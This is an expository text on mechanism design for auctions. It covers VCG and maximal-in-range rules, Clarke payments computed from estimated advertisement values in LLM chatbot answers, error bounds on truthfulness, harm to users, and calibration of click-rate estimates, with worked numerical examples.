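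Even the best range can perform poorly in the worst case. Suppose there are m items and communication can grow only polynomially in m. For general values, Qiu and Weinberg prove that the optimum can exceed the result of any maximal-in-range rule by a factor that grows like m/log m. For submodular values, meaning that an extra item adds less to a larger package, the factor grows roughly like √m. These limits concern how much the bidders must communicate, so faster computers would not remove them. Algorithms that need not be truthful can secure about 63% of the optimum in the submodular case, however many items there are.

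The penalty is smaller in more structured auctions. Dobzinski and Nisan report that the best computationally efficient maximal-in-range rule for large numbers of identical items guarantees half the optimum. Goel and colleagues take any algorithm for their television auction and run it in advance on a list of bid patterns: one advertiser with a positive bid, two with equal bids, three with equal bids, and so on. The resulting allocations form the range. If the original algorithm guarantees a fraction α of the optimum, the truthful version guarantees about α/ln n with n advertisers.

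A restricted range is useful when advertisers want packages, or when an advertisement's value depends on which others appear. A simple slot auction doesn't need one, because exact optimisation is already fast.

### What a bidder can gain from an inexact algorithm

Many auctioneers would rather search all the allocations with a good heuristic than optimise exactly over a few. If they combine the heuristic with the VCG payment formula, they get a VCG-based mechanism, which may not be truthful.

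Nisan and Ronen illustrate the problem with a single item and an algorithm that always chooses the second-highest bidder. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays the third-highest bid, $1 million. Alice could instead bid $1.5 million, becoming the second-highest bidder and winning the item for $1 million. Bob would then want to bid less than Alice, and so on. Carol could win if one of the other two bid below $1 million while the other stayed above it. Because each bidder's best bid depends on what the others bid, no bidder has a dominant strategy.

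Alice gains $300,000 by lying, which is exactly how much value the algorithm loses by choosing Bob instead of her. The VCG formula applies to losers as well as winners. Without Alice, the algorithm would choose Carol, for a value of $1 million. With an honest Alice, it chooses Bob, for $1.7 million, so the formula pays Alice the difference, $700,000. Lying raises her utility from $700,000 to $1 million. If losers paid and received nothing, her gain would be the full $1 million.

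The algorithm's loss always limits the gain in this way. Nisan and Ronen show that bidder i's utility in a VCG-based mechanism is

u_i = w_i(x) + O_i(x) − H_i,

where x is the allocation the algorithm returns and H_i depends only on the other bidders' reports. This holds whether or not x is optimal. Suppose that when bidder i is honest, the algorithm returns an allocation with w_i(x) + O_i(x) = 95, while the best feasible allocation would give 100. No lie can lead to an allocation worth more than 100 by this measure, and H_i stays the same. Bidder i can therefore gain at most 5. In general,

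gain from lying ≤ optimal total − total the algorithm reaches,

with both totals calculated from bidder i's actual values and the others' reports. For an affine maximiser, the limit is the shortfall in the weighted objective divided by λ_i.

An auditor can use this bound without guessing how anyone might lie. No bidder that reported honestly could have gained more than the shortfall by lying. A slower, exact solver can measure the shortfall, or limit it before finishing by proving an upper limit on the optimum. A percentage guarantee can be weak for small bidders, because an algorithm that reaches 99% of a $100,000 optimum may leave a shortfall of $1,000, far more than a small advertiser has at stake.

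### Why an exactly truthful heuristic behaves badly

Nisan and Ronen prove that in combinatorial auctions, where bidders can value any package, a heuristic can be exactly truthful with VCG payments only if it is a maximal-in-range rule, apart from cases with ties.

The proof assumes that a truthful algorithm returns a poor allocation for some set of values, even though it could return a better one, y, for other reports. It starts with reports that produce y and, one bidder at a time, replaces each report with one that puts an enormous value on the items that bidder gets in y. The algorithm must keep choosing y, or a bidder could gain by lying. The proof then replaces these exaggerated reports, again one at a time, with the values from the assumption. Throughout this second stage, y remains the best allocation the algorithm can return, so if the algorithm stopped choosing it, the bidder whose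 report had just changed could gain by exaggerating again. The algorithm must therefore choose y for those values too, which contradicts the assumption.

It follows that a truthful VCG-based combinatorial auction is either optimal or not "reasonable". Nisan and Ronen call an auction reasonable if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. To see why a suboptimal rule fails this test, take an allocation of all the items that is missing from its range. Let each bidder value each item it receives in that allocation at 1, and every other item at 0. Only that allocation gives every bidder everything it wants, so under the rule at least one bidder misses an item that nobody else wants. Most sensible heuristics would handle such an easy case correctly, so they are not exactly truthful with VCG payments.

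Nisan and Ronen leave open whether the theorem holds when values have an upper bound, as they do in many models of advertising, or when the algorithm is randomised. They also prove a harsher result for auctions in which a buyer pays suppliers and costs have no upper limit. In these auctions, a truthful VCG-based rule is either optimal or can produce a cost arbitrarily far above the minimum.

Randomisation can also keep truthful bidding optimal. *A Note on Relaxation and Rounding in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Fadaei, 2016) describes methods that solve an easier problem, such as one that allows bidders to receive fractions of items, and then use a carefully designed lottery to turn the solution into an actual allocation. Truthful bidding maximises a bidder's expected utility under these methods, but a risk-averse bidder may still prefer to lie. Some versions also rely on the ellipsoid method,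 an optimisation procedure too slow for most practical uses.

### Second chances through appeals

In a VCG-based mechanism, a lie benefits a bidder only by leading the algorithm to a better allocation, judged by that bidder's actual values and the others' reports. Nisan and Ronen therefore proposed letting bidders suggest improvements openly. Their second-chance mechanism has four steps:

1. The auctioneer publishes its algorithm and a time limit for appeals.
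2. Each bidder reports its values and submits an appeal, which is a small program that takes everyone's reports and suggests a different set of inputs for the algorithm.
3. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the inputs each appeal suggests. It compares all the resulting allocations using the original reports and chooses the best.
4. The auctioneer calculates VCG payments for that allocation.

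For instance, Alice could honestly report $2 million and submit an appeal that changes her bid to $1.5 million. The algorithm would choose Bob on the original reports and Alice on the altered ones. Judged by the original reports, giving the item to Alice is worth $2 million and giving it to Bob $1.7 million, so Alice wins. If her appeal had produced a worse allocation, the auctioneer would have ignored it. When everyone reports honestly, the outcome is never worse than the one the algorithm chooses from the original reports.

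The argument for truthful bidding depends on what bidders know. A bidder that has studied the algorithm and found situations in which a lie would help can report its actual values and write an appeal that tests the lie in those situations. The auctioneer will then consider every allocation the lie could have produced there and judge them using the bidder's actual values. Nisan and Ronen call such an action feasibly dominant, meaning that the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would serve it better.

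This is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness, because a bidder that could predict its rivals' appeals might find a lie that made those appeals work better, and because the time limit might rule out a useful appeal. To satisfy the participation constraint, the auctioneer must also run the algorithm with each bidder's values set to zero in turn and keep the best allocation it finds.

Nisan and Ronen stressed that nobody had yet tested the mechanism and that bidders would need software to help them write appeals. The extra computation might be acceptable in a large spectrum auction, but a chatbot platform with thousands of advertisers could hardly run a program from each of them before every answer. Auctions that question bidders over several rounds also give them chances to improve the allocation, though bidders' strategies are harder to analyse in these auctions.

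### Which rule to choose

These recommendations assume that honest reports give the auctioneer the bidders' exact values.

| Situation | Rule | Is truthful bidding optimal? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auctioneer can find the exact optimum in time | Ordinary VCG | Yes | It counts only the bidders' values |
| The designer also wants to count users' interests or favour some bidders | Affine maximiser, with the weights and scores in the payments | Yes, if weights and scores don't depend on reports | Bidders' total value may fall |
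| A full search is too slow, but a useful smaller set is searchable | Maximal-in-range | Yes, if the set doesn't depend on reports | The best allocation may be outside the set |
| Each bidder reports one number | A rule under which a higher bid never wins less | Yes, with suitable payments | Clarke payments may not be the right ones |
| A heuristic gets close to the optimum | VCG-based mechanism | Approximately, with any gain limited by the shortfall | A small percentage shortfall may be a large sum |
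| A suitable lottery exists and bidders care only about average results | Randomised relaxation and rounding | Yes, on average | Individual outcomes are uncertain, and some methods are slow |
| Stakes are high and there is time for extra computation | Second-chance mechanism | Only as far as bidders know | Bidders must write appeals and the auctioneer must run them |

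## Computing Clarke payments and reading them as the price of harm to others

In the three-advertiser example, an auctioneer that runs an ordinary VCG auction on the estimates puts A in slot 1 and C in slot 2, for a proxy welfare of 15.5. It then calculates what A and C owe as in a textbook VCG auction, but every figure is an estimate, so a payment can differ from the loss a winner actually causes.

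### Calculating the payments

The auctioneer solves the allocation problem once with all bidders and once for each winner with that winner left out, then applies the Clarke formula to the estimated totals.

| Winner | Best estimated total without it | What the others get now | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 (B in slot 1, C in slot 2) | 4.5 | 8 |
| C | 14 (A in slot 1, B in slot 2) | 11 | 3 |

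An auditor can also check these figures through A's contribution to the estimated total. A's presence raises that total from 12.5 to 15.5, a contribution of 3, and A's payment is its estimated value of 11 minus that contribution, or 8. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) points out that when two allocations tie for first place, the payments depend on which one the auctioneer picks, but each bidder's value minus its payment does not. That difference is the bidder's contribution, which is the same under either allocation. When the auction runs on estimates, this holds only for estimated values, and two allocations that tie on the estimates may differ widely in true welfare.

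Every solve has to use the same constraints, including any restricted range, as in the feed auction in *MIRT* (2026). It also has to use the same estimates, so a platform that scores coherence with a language model should save the scores. If it rescored before solving without A, and the estimate for B in slot 1 came back as 7 instead of 8, A's payment would fall by 1 only because the score had changed. Where one bidder can win several slots, the auctioneer must remove all of that bidder's advertisements together and compute a single payment, as *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) does. Otherwise the bidder would be charged for harm that its advertisements do to each other.

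Xu and colleagues give a worked example from their prototype. A user asks for travel advice and the platform inserts two advertisements. Alpha Trip, a travel company, bids X/2 on Airlines and X/2 on Hotels, which gives it a proxy value of X at the start of the answer. Beta Buy bids 20 on Electronics, but its proxy value is only 5 because electronics fit the answer badly. Gamma Map takes the other place with a proxy value of 16.25. Once X exceeds 5, Alpha Trip displaces Beta Buy and pays 5.

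The example also shows how a bad estimate affects a payment. Because the platform gives both genres a coherence of 1, Alpha Trip's proxy value is at least twice what it should be. If X is 6 and the bids are accurate for this slot, the slot is worth at most 3 to Alpha Trip, but it pays 5.

### Payments compared with true harm

We can find the true harm that A and C cause by keeping the auctioneer's allocation and repeating the calculation with actual values. Without A, the best total would be 13, with B in slot 1 and C in slot 2. C gets 4 under the auctioneer's allocation, so A reduces the others' total value by 9. Without C, the best total would be 15, with B in slot 1 and A in slot 2. A gets 10 under the auctioneer's allocation, so C reduces the others' total value by 5.

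| Advertiser | Payment | True harm in the chosen allocation | Actual value of what it gets | Payment if the auctioneer knew the actual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

C pays 3 for a place that is worth 4 to it but reduces the others' welfare by 5. C gains 1 from the deal, but total welfare would be 1 higher if C were left out, which is the whole welfare gap in this example. This can't happen in a VCG auction with exact values, because a winner's payment equals the harm it causes and never exceeds its value. Here the auctioneer estimates the harm at 3 and C's value at 4.5, so C appears to belong in the allocation.

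The last column shows what everyone would pay if the auctioneer had chosen the true optimum. A would pay 4 instead of 8, mostly because it would get slot 2 instead of slot 1. An auditor checking whether a winner paid for the harm it caused should compare its payment with the true harm in the actual allocation, not with the last column.

Mahuze, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection*, make a related distinction between declared and true harm in a market where large electricity users trade obligations to cut their consumption. A Clarke payment there equals the declared harm to others, which is the true harm if everyone bids truthfully. In an auction on estimates, honest bids don't guarantee that payments equal the true harm. All three advertisers in the example bid honestly, and both payments are still too low.

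### How far a payment can be off

The error bound d limits the mistake. Suppose the auctioneer shows exactly K advertisements, at least K bidders remain when one leaves, and everyone reports truthfully.

Without bidder i, the highest estimated total and the highest actual total differ by at most Kd, even if they come from different allocations. For any one allocation, the total adds up K values, so its estimated and actual versions differ by at most Kd. The allocation with the highest actual total therefore has an estimated total at most Kd lower, so the highest estimated total is also at most Kd below the highest actual total. Exchanging estimated and actual values in this argument gives the bound in the other direction.

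What the others get in the chosen allocation adds up K − 1 values, so that figure is off by at most (K − 1)d. Together,

|payment − true harm| ≤ Kd + (K − 1)d = (2K − 1)d.

With two advertisements and d = 1, the limit is 3. A's payment is off by 1 and C's by 2. With five advertisements the limit is 9d.

The error in a payment can reach the limit. Suppose a winner pushes one rival from slot 1 to slot 2 and another from slot 2 to no slot. If the platform underestimates each rival's value for the slot it lost by d, and overestimates the first rival's value for slot 2 by d, the payment is 3d too low.

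The error is often much smaller, because a bidder that keeps the same slot whether or not the winner takes part adds the same error to both totals, and the two errors cancel. When the auctioneer removes A, C stays in slot 2, so the mistake in C's estimate has no effect on A's payment. The only remaining error is in B's value for slot 1, which the platform estimates at 8 instead of 9. Long chains of moves make payments unreliable, but if removing a winner would bring in one replacement and move nobody else, under both the estimates and the actual values, the payment is off by at most d, however many advertisements there are.

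### Removing a bidder or setting its bid to zero

Textbooks usually describe the Clarke payment as a comparison with the same auction without the bidder. Another version keeps the bidder in but sets its bids to zero. The two versions give the same payment in most auctions, but *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes one where they differ.

Their auction sells faster service from a language model when requests are queueing. A request's priority is the share of the other requests that come after it, so the first in line has priority 1 and the last has priority 0. Suppose three users would pay $6, $4 and nothing for full priority. Served in that order, they have priorities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the total value is $6 + $2 = $8. If the auctioneer removes the third request, the second becomes the last in line and its priority falls to 0. The other two users' total value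 is then $6, so the formula gives a payment of $6 − $8 = −$2, which means the platform would have to pay $2 to a user who bid nothing.

Nobody's service got slower in that comparison, since the second request still waits behind only one other. Setting the third user's bid to zero but leaving the request in the queue avoids the problem, because the best total for the others is then $8 and the third user pays nothing. In Harris and colleagues' system, removing requests would also change which schedules are possible, because the server handles requests that begin with the same text as a group.

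A slot auction that must show exactly K advertisements has a similar problem when only K advertisers exist. Suppose C drops out of the running example, leaving A and B for two slots. The auctioneer puts A in slot 1 and B in slot 2, for an estimated total of 14. Without either advertiser, no allocation is possible, because one advertiser can't fill two slots. A program that recorded the impossible case as a total of zero would pay 3 to A and 11 to B.

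Xu and colleagues' formula avoids this if the software follows it literally. It leaves out bidder i's value but still searches all allocations of K advertisements, including those in which bidder i appears. The best such allocation for B puts B in slot 1 and A in slot 2, which is worth 8 to B. A therefore pays 8 − 3 = 5. B pays nothing, since A already has the slot it values most. With more than K advertisers and no negative values, removing the bidder outright gives the same payments, because another advertiser can always take the missing bidder's place without lowering the total.

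### Computing cost and slot prices

With K winners, the auctioneer solves K + 1 allocation problems. Xu and colleagues needed 1.25 seconds for 100,000 advertisers and 100 candidate slots, including the payments for all five winners. With 10,000 advertisers, the full calculation took about 0.13 seconds. They drew the coherence scores at random, so these times exclude the time needed to compute real ones. Their better-performing scoring method queries a language model separately for each slot, which could easily take longer than the auction.

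A platform could reduce the work further without changing the result. If an advertisement in some slot is not among the K highest-valued for that slot, at least one of those K is unused, and replacing the advertisement with the unused one can't lower the total. The auctioneer therefore needs to consider only the top K advertisers for each slot, or the top K + 1 to compute payments as well. With five advertisements and 100 slots, that is at most 600 of the 100,000 advertisers.

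VCG payments can also be computed without a separate solve for each winner. *The Ad Types Problem* (Colini-Baldeschi, Mestre and colleagues, 2019), a study of feed advertising by researchers mostly at Facebook, shows how to get them from the calculation that finds the allocation. The algorithm assigns a price to each slot and a surplus to each advertiser so that price plus surplus is at least the advertiser's value for the slot. The lowest prices that meet this condition are the payments. In this setting, computing the payments then takes about as long as computing the allocation alone, whereas solving again for every winner multiplies the time by roughly the number of slots. Harris and colleagues found a comparable shortcut for their queue. Lowering one user's bids to zero can only move that user's groups of requests later, so their algorithm adds up the effects of those moves instead of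 rebuilding the schedule for each user.

In the running example, the slot prices are 8 and 3, which clear the market under the estimates. A does best with slot 1, for a surplus of 3, and C does best with slot 2, for a surplus of 1.5. B would gain nothing from buying either slot.

On the actual values they don't. At those prices A would gain 2 from slot 1 but 3 from slot 2, B would gain 1 from slot 1, and C would gain 1 from slot 2. A and C both want slot 2, while B, who got nothing, would pay more than 8 for slot 1, which A received. The correct prices are 8 and 4. Even though the price of slot 1 is right, an error of 1 in the price of slot 2 is enough to leave one advertiser in the wrong slot and another without a slot.

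### Harm to people who do not bid

A Clarke payment reflects harm only to those whose values are included in the welfare objective. Xu and colleagues define social welfare as the combined utility of the advertisers and the platform, so harm to a user from an advertisement inserted into their travel plan does not affect any payment.

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from this omission has no upper limit. Suppose a seller of fake medicine values a single advertising slot at 10, the next bidder values it at 6, and the medicine would do 100 of harm to people who see the advertisement. The seller wins and pays 6. The slot goes to the bidder who values it most, as the auction intends, but total welfare is −90 once the harm to the victims is counted.

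Users can't easily solve this by bidding against advertisements. Bidding would favour people with more money, and, as Parker and colleagues note, a person has to look at a message to judge whether it deserves attention and can't get that attention back. They propose that the auctioneer audit some advertisers after the auction and charge penalties based on the harm it finds. Measuring that harm is the hard part of any such scheme. An auctioneer that audits one advertiser in ten can charge those it audits ten times the intended penalty. Advertisers that expect large penalties stay out, and those that enter still bid truthfully. Using data from the social network X, Parker and colleagues estimate a possible gain for political advertisements of $1–10 million a month, though they call the figure illustrative and too rough to be a forecast.

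Some evidence suggests that users mind advertisements in chatbot answers. In April 2025, Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people about such advertisements. About 65% rated them unacceptable and 4% acceptable, and the most common worry was that hidden advertising would influence people who trusted the answer. But the survey took place in China, and every participant had a college degree or was studying for one. It also covered such advertisements only in general, so a platform can't use it to determine how much a particular advertisement in a particular gap harms a user.

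With such a figure, the platform could add the cost to its objective as a negative outcome score and include the score in the payments. Even then, winners would not be charged for this cost if the number of advertisements is fixed. Suppose each advertisement costs users 3.5. If the platform always shows two, users lose 7 whoever wins, and A and C still pay 8 and 3. If the platform may show fewer, C's payment rises to 3.5, because without C the platform would leave slot 2 empty rather than show B's advertisement, which is worth only 3 there. At a cost of 5 per advertisement, the platform would show only A.

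Han and Dai (2026) use this approach in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, giving ad-free text its own value in the objective and letting the auction decide how many advertisements to show. Each advertiser faces a reserve price, a minimum bid that rises with the relevance of the ad-free text and falls with the relevance of the advertisement. In a test with a question about visiting Hawaii, an airline and a lodging company met their reserves, while a restaurant guide bid 2, just short of its reserve of about 2.06. But the payment formula does not include the reserve, so if the auction would charge the guide less than 2 once it was eligible, the guide could gain by bidding slightly above its value.

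Han and Dai assumed a value for ad-free text and left learning it from users to future work. Stourm and Bax (2014) instead propose a charge that works like a pollution tax and equals the future revenue a platform loses when an advertisement drives people away. Bax (2019), in *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types*, explains how to collect such charges per view or per click. These charges don't account for harm to users who are annoyed or misled but keep using the service.

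### What the payments do to revenue

The auctioneer in the running example collects 8 + 3 = 11, but would collect 12 with exact values. The advertisers' combined gain after payments is 3 in both cases, so the auctioneer bears the whole welfare loss of 1 here. The loss would be split differently with other numbers.

Ausubel and Milgrom report that all efficient auctions have the same average revenue when bidders' values are independent and losers neither pay nor receive anything, so a seller that insists on an efficient allocation can't expect to earn more than it would with VCG. When bidders want packages, though, VCG revenue can fall as competition increases. In their spectrum example, the seller's revenue would rise from zero to $2 billion if one of the two single-licence bidders stayed away. Two bidders who should lose because they value a licence at only $0.5 billion each could also agree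 to bid $2 billion each and win both licences for nothing. Neither problem arises when each advertiser is limited to one slot and one advertisement's value doesn't depend on the others shown, whatever numbers the platform puts in its table of estimates.

Revenue still depends heavily on having enough rivals. With only A and B competing for two slots, revenue is 5. It can be negative in a market where participants trade with one another. Mahuze and colleagues warn that VCG payments in their electricity market might need an outside subsidy.

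Better estimates can reduce the platform's revenue. Suppose two advertisers compete for one slot. In half of all conversations the slot is worth 10 to the first and 2 to the second, and in the other half the values are reversed. If the platform can't tell these conversations apart, both advertisers truthfully bid their average value of 6, and the winner pays 6. Average welfare is also 6, since the slot goes to the advertiser who values it more only half the time. If the platform learns to tell the conversations apart, that advertiser always wins and welfare rises to 10, but the winner pays only 2. A platform that cares mainly about revenue may therefore have little reason to improve its estimates.

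Revenue per advertisement can also be misleading. In Han and Dai's Hawaii test, their VCG auction earned 1.07 per advertisement, in units that combine price and relevance, while an earlier design that always inserts three advertisements earned 0.88. The VCG auction showed only two advertisements, so it earned about 2.14 per answer, 19% less than the earlier design's 2.64.

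## Checking truthful bidding and participation in true values

A VCG auction run on estimates is exactly truthful in proxy utility, but bidders care about true utility, which uses the slot's actual value instead of the estimate. The error bound d limits how much the two utilities can differ.

### The 2d and d guarantees

Suppose an auction is exactly truthful and satisfies participation in proxy utility. For fixed reports, bidder i's slot and payment are the same whether we measure its true utility or its proxy utility. The two utilities therefore differ by |w_ij − q_ij|, which is at most d, if the bidder gets slot j, and are equal if it gets no slot.

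Write u for bidder i's true utility and ũ for its proxy utility. For any lie,

u(lie) ≤ ũ(lie) + d ≤ ũ(truth) + d ≤ u(truth) + 2d.

The first and last steps switch between true and proxy utility, and each switch loses at most d. The middle step holds because an honest report maximises proxy utility. A bidder can therefore gain at most 2d by lying, whatever the others report. An honest bidder's proxy utility is never negative, so its true utility is at least −d.

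Xu and colleagues prove this with (e_V + e_C) v̄ in place of d. The proof doesn't use the Clarke formula, so it also applies to affine maximisers and auctions over a restricted range.

In the three-advertiser example, d is 1, so no advertiser can gain more than 2 by lying or lose more than 1 by bidding truthfully. A designer who knew only the two error measures would calculate limits of 8 and 4, which are weak guarantees when no slot is worth more than 10 to anyone.

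A similar argument works when the auction is randomized and charges per click. In *Truthful by Omission*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) design an auction that leaves out some advertisements at random, so that an advertiser's overall chance of a click doesn't depend on where its advertisement falls in the text. Honest bidding is optimal on average if the platform's click rates are correct. If the computed chance of a click is instead off by at most Δ, and no value or bid exceeds V per click, average true utility differs from average computed utility by at most VΔ. A lie therefore gains at most 2VΔ on average.

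### When bidders reach these limits

With a single slot, a bidder gains at most d by lying. The rivals' bids set a price p, which the bidder pays only if it wins. If its estimated value is below p and its actual value w is above, an honest bidder misses a profitable slot, and lying gains it w − p. If its estimated value is above p and its actual value is below, an honest bidder overpays, and lying saves it p − w. Since p lies between the estimate and the actual value, neither amount can exceed d. Losing is worth exactly zero, so only the value of winning carries an error.

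A tie is enough to reach both the limit on gains from misreporting and the limit on losses from participating. Suppose the auctioneer estimates a bidder's value for a slot at 6 when it is really 7, and a rival with an estimate of 6 wins the tie. By bidding slightly more, the bidder wins the slot for 6 and gains 1, which is d. If the slot were really worth 5 and the honest bidder won the tie, it would pay 6 and lose 1, which is also d.

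To gain 2d, a bidder needs two slots with opposite errors. Suppose two slots are worth 5 and 7 to it, the auctioneer estimates both at 6, so d is 1, and both are free because nobody else wants them. If the tie-breaking rule gives an honest bidder the first slot, it gets 5. By submitting a report that ranks the second slot higher, it gets 7, a gain of 2. The tie need not be exact. With estimates of 6.01 and 5.99, the gain is still 2 and d is 1.01.

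### What a profitable lie does

Recall that bidder i wants the allocation that maximises w_i(x) + O_i(x), its own actual value plus the others' proxy values, while an honest report makes the auctioneer maximise q_i(x) + O_i(x). A well-informed lie corrects the auctioneer's error about the liar and leaves the errors about everyone else in place. The most it can gain is

max [w_i(x) + O_i(x)] − [w_i(x_Q) + O_i(x_Q)],

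where x_Q is the allocation that follows an honest report. The gain from exploiting an inexact solver has the same form, but here the auctioneer can't calculate it, because it doesn't know w_i.

If the estimates for the other bidders are exact, w_i(x) + O_i(x) is true welfare, so the lie raises welfare by as much as the bidder gains from it. If they are not exact, the lie may reduce welfare. Suppose one slot is worth 7 to the first bidder and 7.5 to the second, and the auctioneer estimates these values at 6 and 6.5. The first bidder can overbid, win the slot for 6.5 and gain 0.5, but welfare falls from 7.5 to 7.

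In the three-advertiser example, no advertiser can gain by lying if the others bid honestly. The auctioneer's choice of A in slot 1 and C in slot 2 does not maximise true welfare, but it already maximises each advertiser's actual value plus the others' estimates, with totals of 14.5 for A, 15.5 for B and 15 for C. Honest bidding leaves A with a true utility of 2, B with 0 and C with 1, so none of them loses by taking part.

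A and B must both change their estimates to fix the error. If B alone raises its estimate for slot 1 from 8 to 9, only A's payment changes, rising from 8 to 9 and leaving A with a utility of 1. A can then do better by correcting its own estimates for slots 1 and 2 from 11 and 5 to 10 and 6. The auctioneer then chooses the true optimum. A pays 4.5 for slot 2 and gains 1.5, while B pays 8.5 for slot 1 and gains 0.5.

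### Whether bidders know enough to lie well

A bidder can lie profitably only if it knows something about its value that the auctioneer has missed, and enough about the estimates and rival bids to tell which way to shift its bid. Xu and colleagues point out that advertisers don't know the actual genre values or coherences when they bid. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studies a second-price auction that ranks advertisements by bid times quality score. Under its assumptions, truthful bidding is weakly dominant even though no bidder knows what score its own advertisement will get. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, doubt that advertisers can add information about click rates by adjusting their bids, since search engines know much more about clicks than advertisers do.

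That argument is weaker for value that arises after the click. A hotel chain knows its own bookings and margins, which the platform may never see. An advertiser can also learn about a persistent error without seeing any conversation. If the travel company that overpaid in Xu and colleagues' prototype notices that such slots keep earning it less than it pays for them and halves its bids, it stops losing money.

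The bid format limits which errors an advertiser can correct. In the three-advertiser example, B can make both of its estimates exact by bidding 12 on Airlines and 0 on Hotels, and A can do the same by bidding 12 and 4. This works because there are two genres and two slots with different estimated coherences. If the platform gave both slots the same coherences, no pair of bids could make one slot look better than the other. An advertiser's genre bids also apply to thousands of answers, so a bid that corrects an error in one answer creates errors in others. Advertisers can therefore exploit mostly errors that recur across answers.

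### When calibration restores the exact guarantees

Errors that no bidder can predict do not weaken the incentive to bid honestly. The errors are unpredictable in this sense if each q_ij equals the expected value of w_ij given everything the auctioneer uses to allocate and price, including all the honest bids, all the estimates and the tie-breaking rule, and if bidder i has no further information about w_ij.

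Given that information, any report bidder i might submit leads to a definite slot j and payment p_i. Its expected true utility is therefore

E[w_ij] − p_i = q_ij − p_i,

which is its proxy utility. This holds for every report, so the report that maximises proxy utility also maximises expected true utility, and an honest bidder's expected true utility is never negative. Truthful bidding and participation then hold exactly in expectation, however large d is. A bidder can still lose money in a particular auction, for example by paying 6 for a slot that turns out to be worth 5.

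Both conditions matter. In the earlier example, two advertisers' values for a slot switch between 10 and 2 from one conversation to another. The platform's estimate of 6 for each is correct on average, and an honest advertiser breaks even. If one advertiser could tell when the slot was worth 10 and bid separately for each conversation, it would bid high then and low otherwise. It would win only slots worth 10, for an average profit of 2 per conversation.

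The condition on "everything the auctioneer uses" is stricter than ordinary calibration, which checks each estimate on its own. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that satisfies ordinary calibration but not the stricter condition. Two advertisements each have a click rate of 0.5 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The platform knows the rates but issues estimates just above or below 0.75. With an adjustment of 0.01, the estimates and average actual rates are as follows:

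| Estimates, advertisements 1 and 2 | Probability | Average actual click rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76, 0.74 | 0.25 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.74, 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.5, 1 |
| 0.76, 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| 0.74, 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.98, 0.98 |

Each estimate is calibrated on its own. For instance, when advertisement 1 has an estimate of 0.76, its actual rate averages (1 + 0.52)/2 = 0.76. But the auction compares the two estimates, and together they give much more information than either alone.

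Bergemann and colleagues' auction charges per click. Suppose a platform instead charged for the slot, using a second-price auction on these estimates, and both advertisers valued a click at $1. Advertiser 1 sees its own estimate of 0.76 and bids honestly. Against a rival with an estimate of 0.74, it pays $0.74 for a slot worth $1. Against a rival at 0.76, it wins half the ties and pays $0.76 for a slot worth $0.52. Its average profit is $0.07. If it claims a click is worth only $0.98, it still beats a rival at 0.74 but loses every tie, and its average profit rises to $0.13.

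*Optimal Calibrated Signaling in Digital Auctions* (2025) describes calibrated signals as ones that bidders can take at face value, and assumes that they do so when they bid. When each signal is calibrated only on its own, taking it at face value gives a bidder the right average click rate for an advertisement, but not always the right bid.

Calibration can also be hard to achieve because the auction determines which advertisements the platform observes. McMahan and Muralidharan give an example with two advertisements that receive the same prediction. One has a true click rate of 0.7 and a bid of 4, and the other has a rate of 0.1 and a bid of 2. The platform shows an advertisement if its bid times the prediction is at least 1. With a prediction of 0.7, the platform shows both and observes an average rate of 0.4. If it lowers the prediction to 0.4 to match, it shows only the first advertisement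 and observes a rate of 0.7. Repeated correction therefore makes the prediction alternate between 0.7 and 0.4 forever. No single prediction that leads the platform to show any advertisements is calibrated for the ones shown.

This problem disappears if the bid and the search query carry no information about the click rate beyond the prediction. McMahan and Muralidharan call that condition strong but not unrealistic, and suggest testing it by randomly changing the mix of advertisements shown.

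### Bidders who are unsure of their own values

So far, honest bidders have known what to report. Even a bidder that is unsure of its value can bid the average if it can put probabilities on the possibilities. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu study bidders who know only a set of possible values and have no single probability distribution over them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Let δ be the largest gap between the highest and lowest values a bidder considers possible for the same thing. Unlike d, which measures the auctioneer's error, δ measures the bidder's uncertainty.

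Truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy, even in a second-price auction, when a bidder knows its value only within a range. If an item may be worth anything from 4 to 6 and the price turns out to be 5, a bid of 6 is better than a bid of 4 when the value is 6 and worse when it is 4.

Letting bidders report the whole set doesn't help. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) proves that an auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy for bidders must largely ignore their reports. Suppose a single item is for sale and two possible sets share two values. A bidder with either of those values must be indifferent between reporting the two sets, and this can hold for both values only if the two reports give the same chance of winning and the same expected payment. A chain of overlapping sets can connect low values to high ones, so a bidder with an enormous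 value may have no better chance of winning than one with a value near zero. *Knightian Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2018) shows that, with a high enough ceiling on values, no such auction with n bidders can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best possible welfare, which is the share guaranteed by giving the item to a random bidder.

Better guarantees require a weaker standard of rational bidding. One option is to assume only that bidders avoid dominated reports. A report is dominated if another does at least as well for every value the bidder considers possible and every set of rival bids, and sometimes does better. Another is to assume that bidders minimise regret, where the regret of a report is the most the bidder could lose by submitting it instead of the best report in hindsight.

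The table gives Chiesa and colleagues' results for m items and n bidders. δ applies to each copy of the item in the first row and to each package in the other two.

| Auction | Assumption about bidders | Worst-case loss of true welfare | Ten items, two bidders, δ = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey, identical items | Avoid dominated reports | At most 2mδ | $20 |
| VCG, any packages | Avoid dominated reports | Can reach (2^m − 3)δ or more | $1,021 or more |
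| VCG, any packages | Minimise regret | At most 2 min(n, m) δ | $4 |

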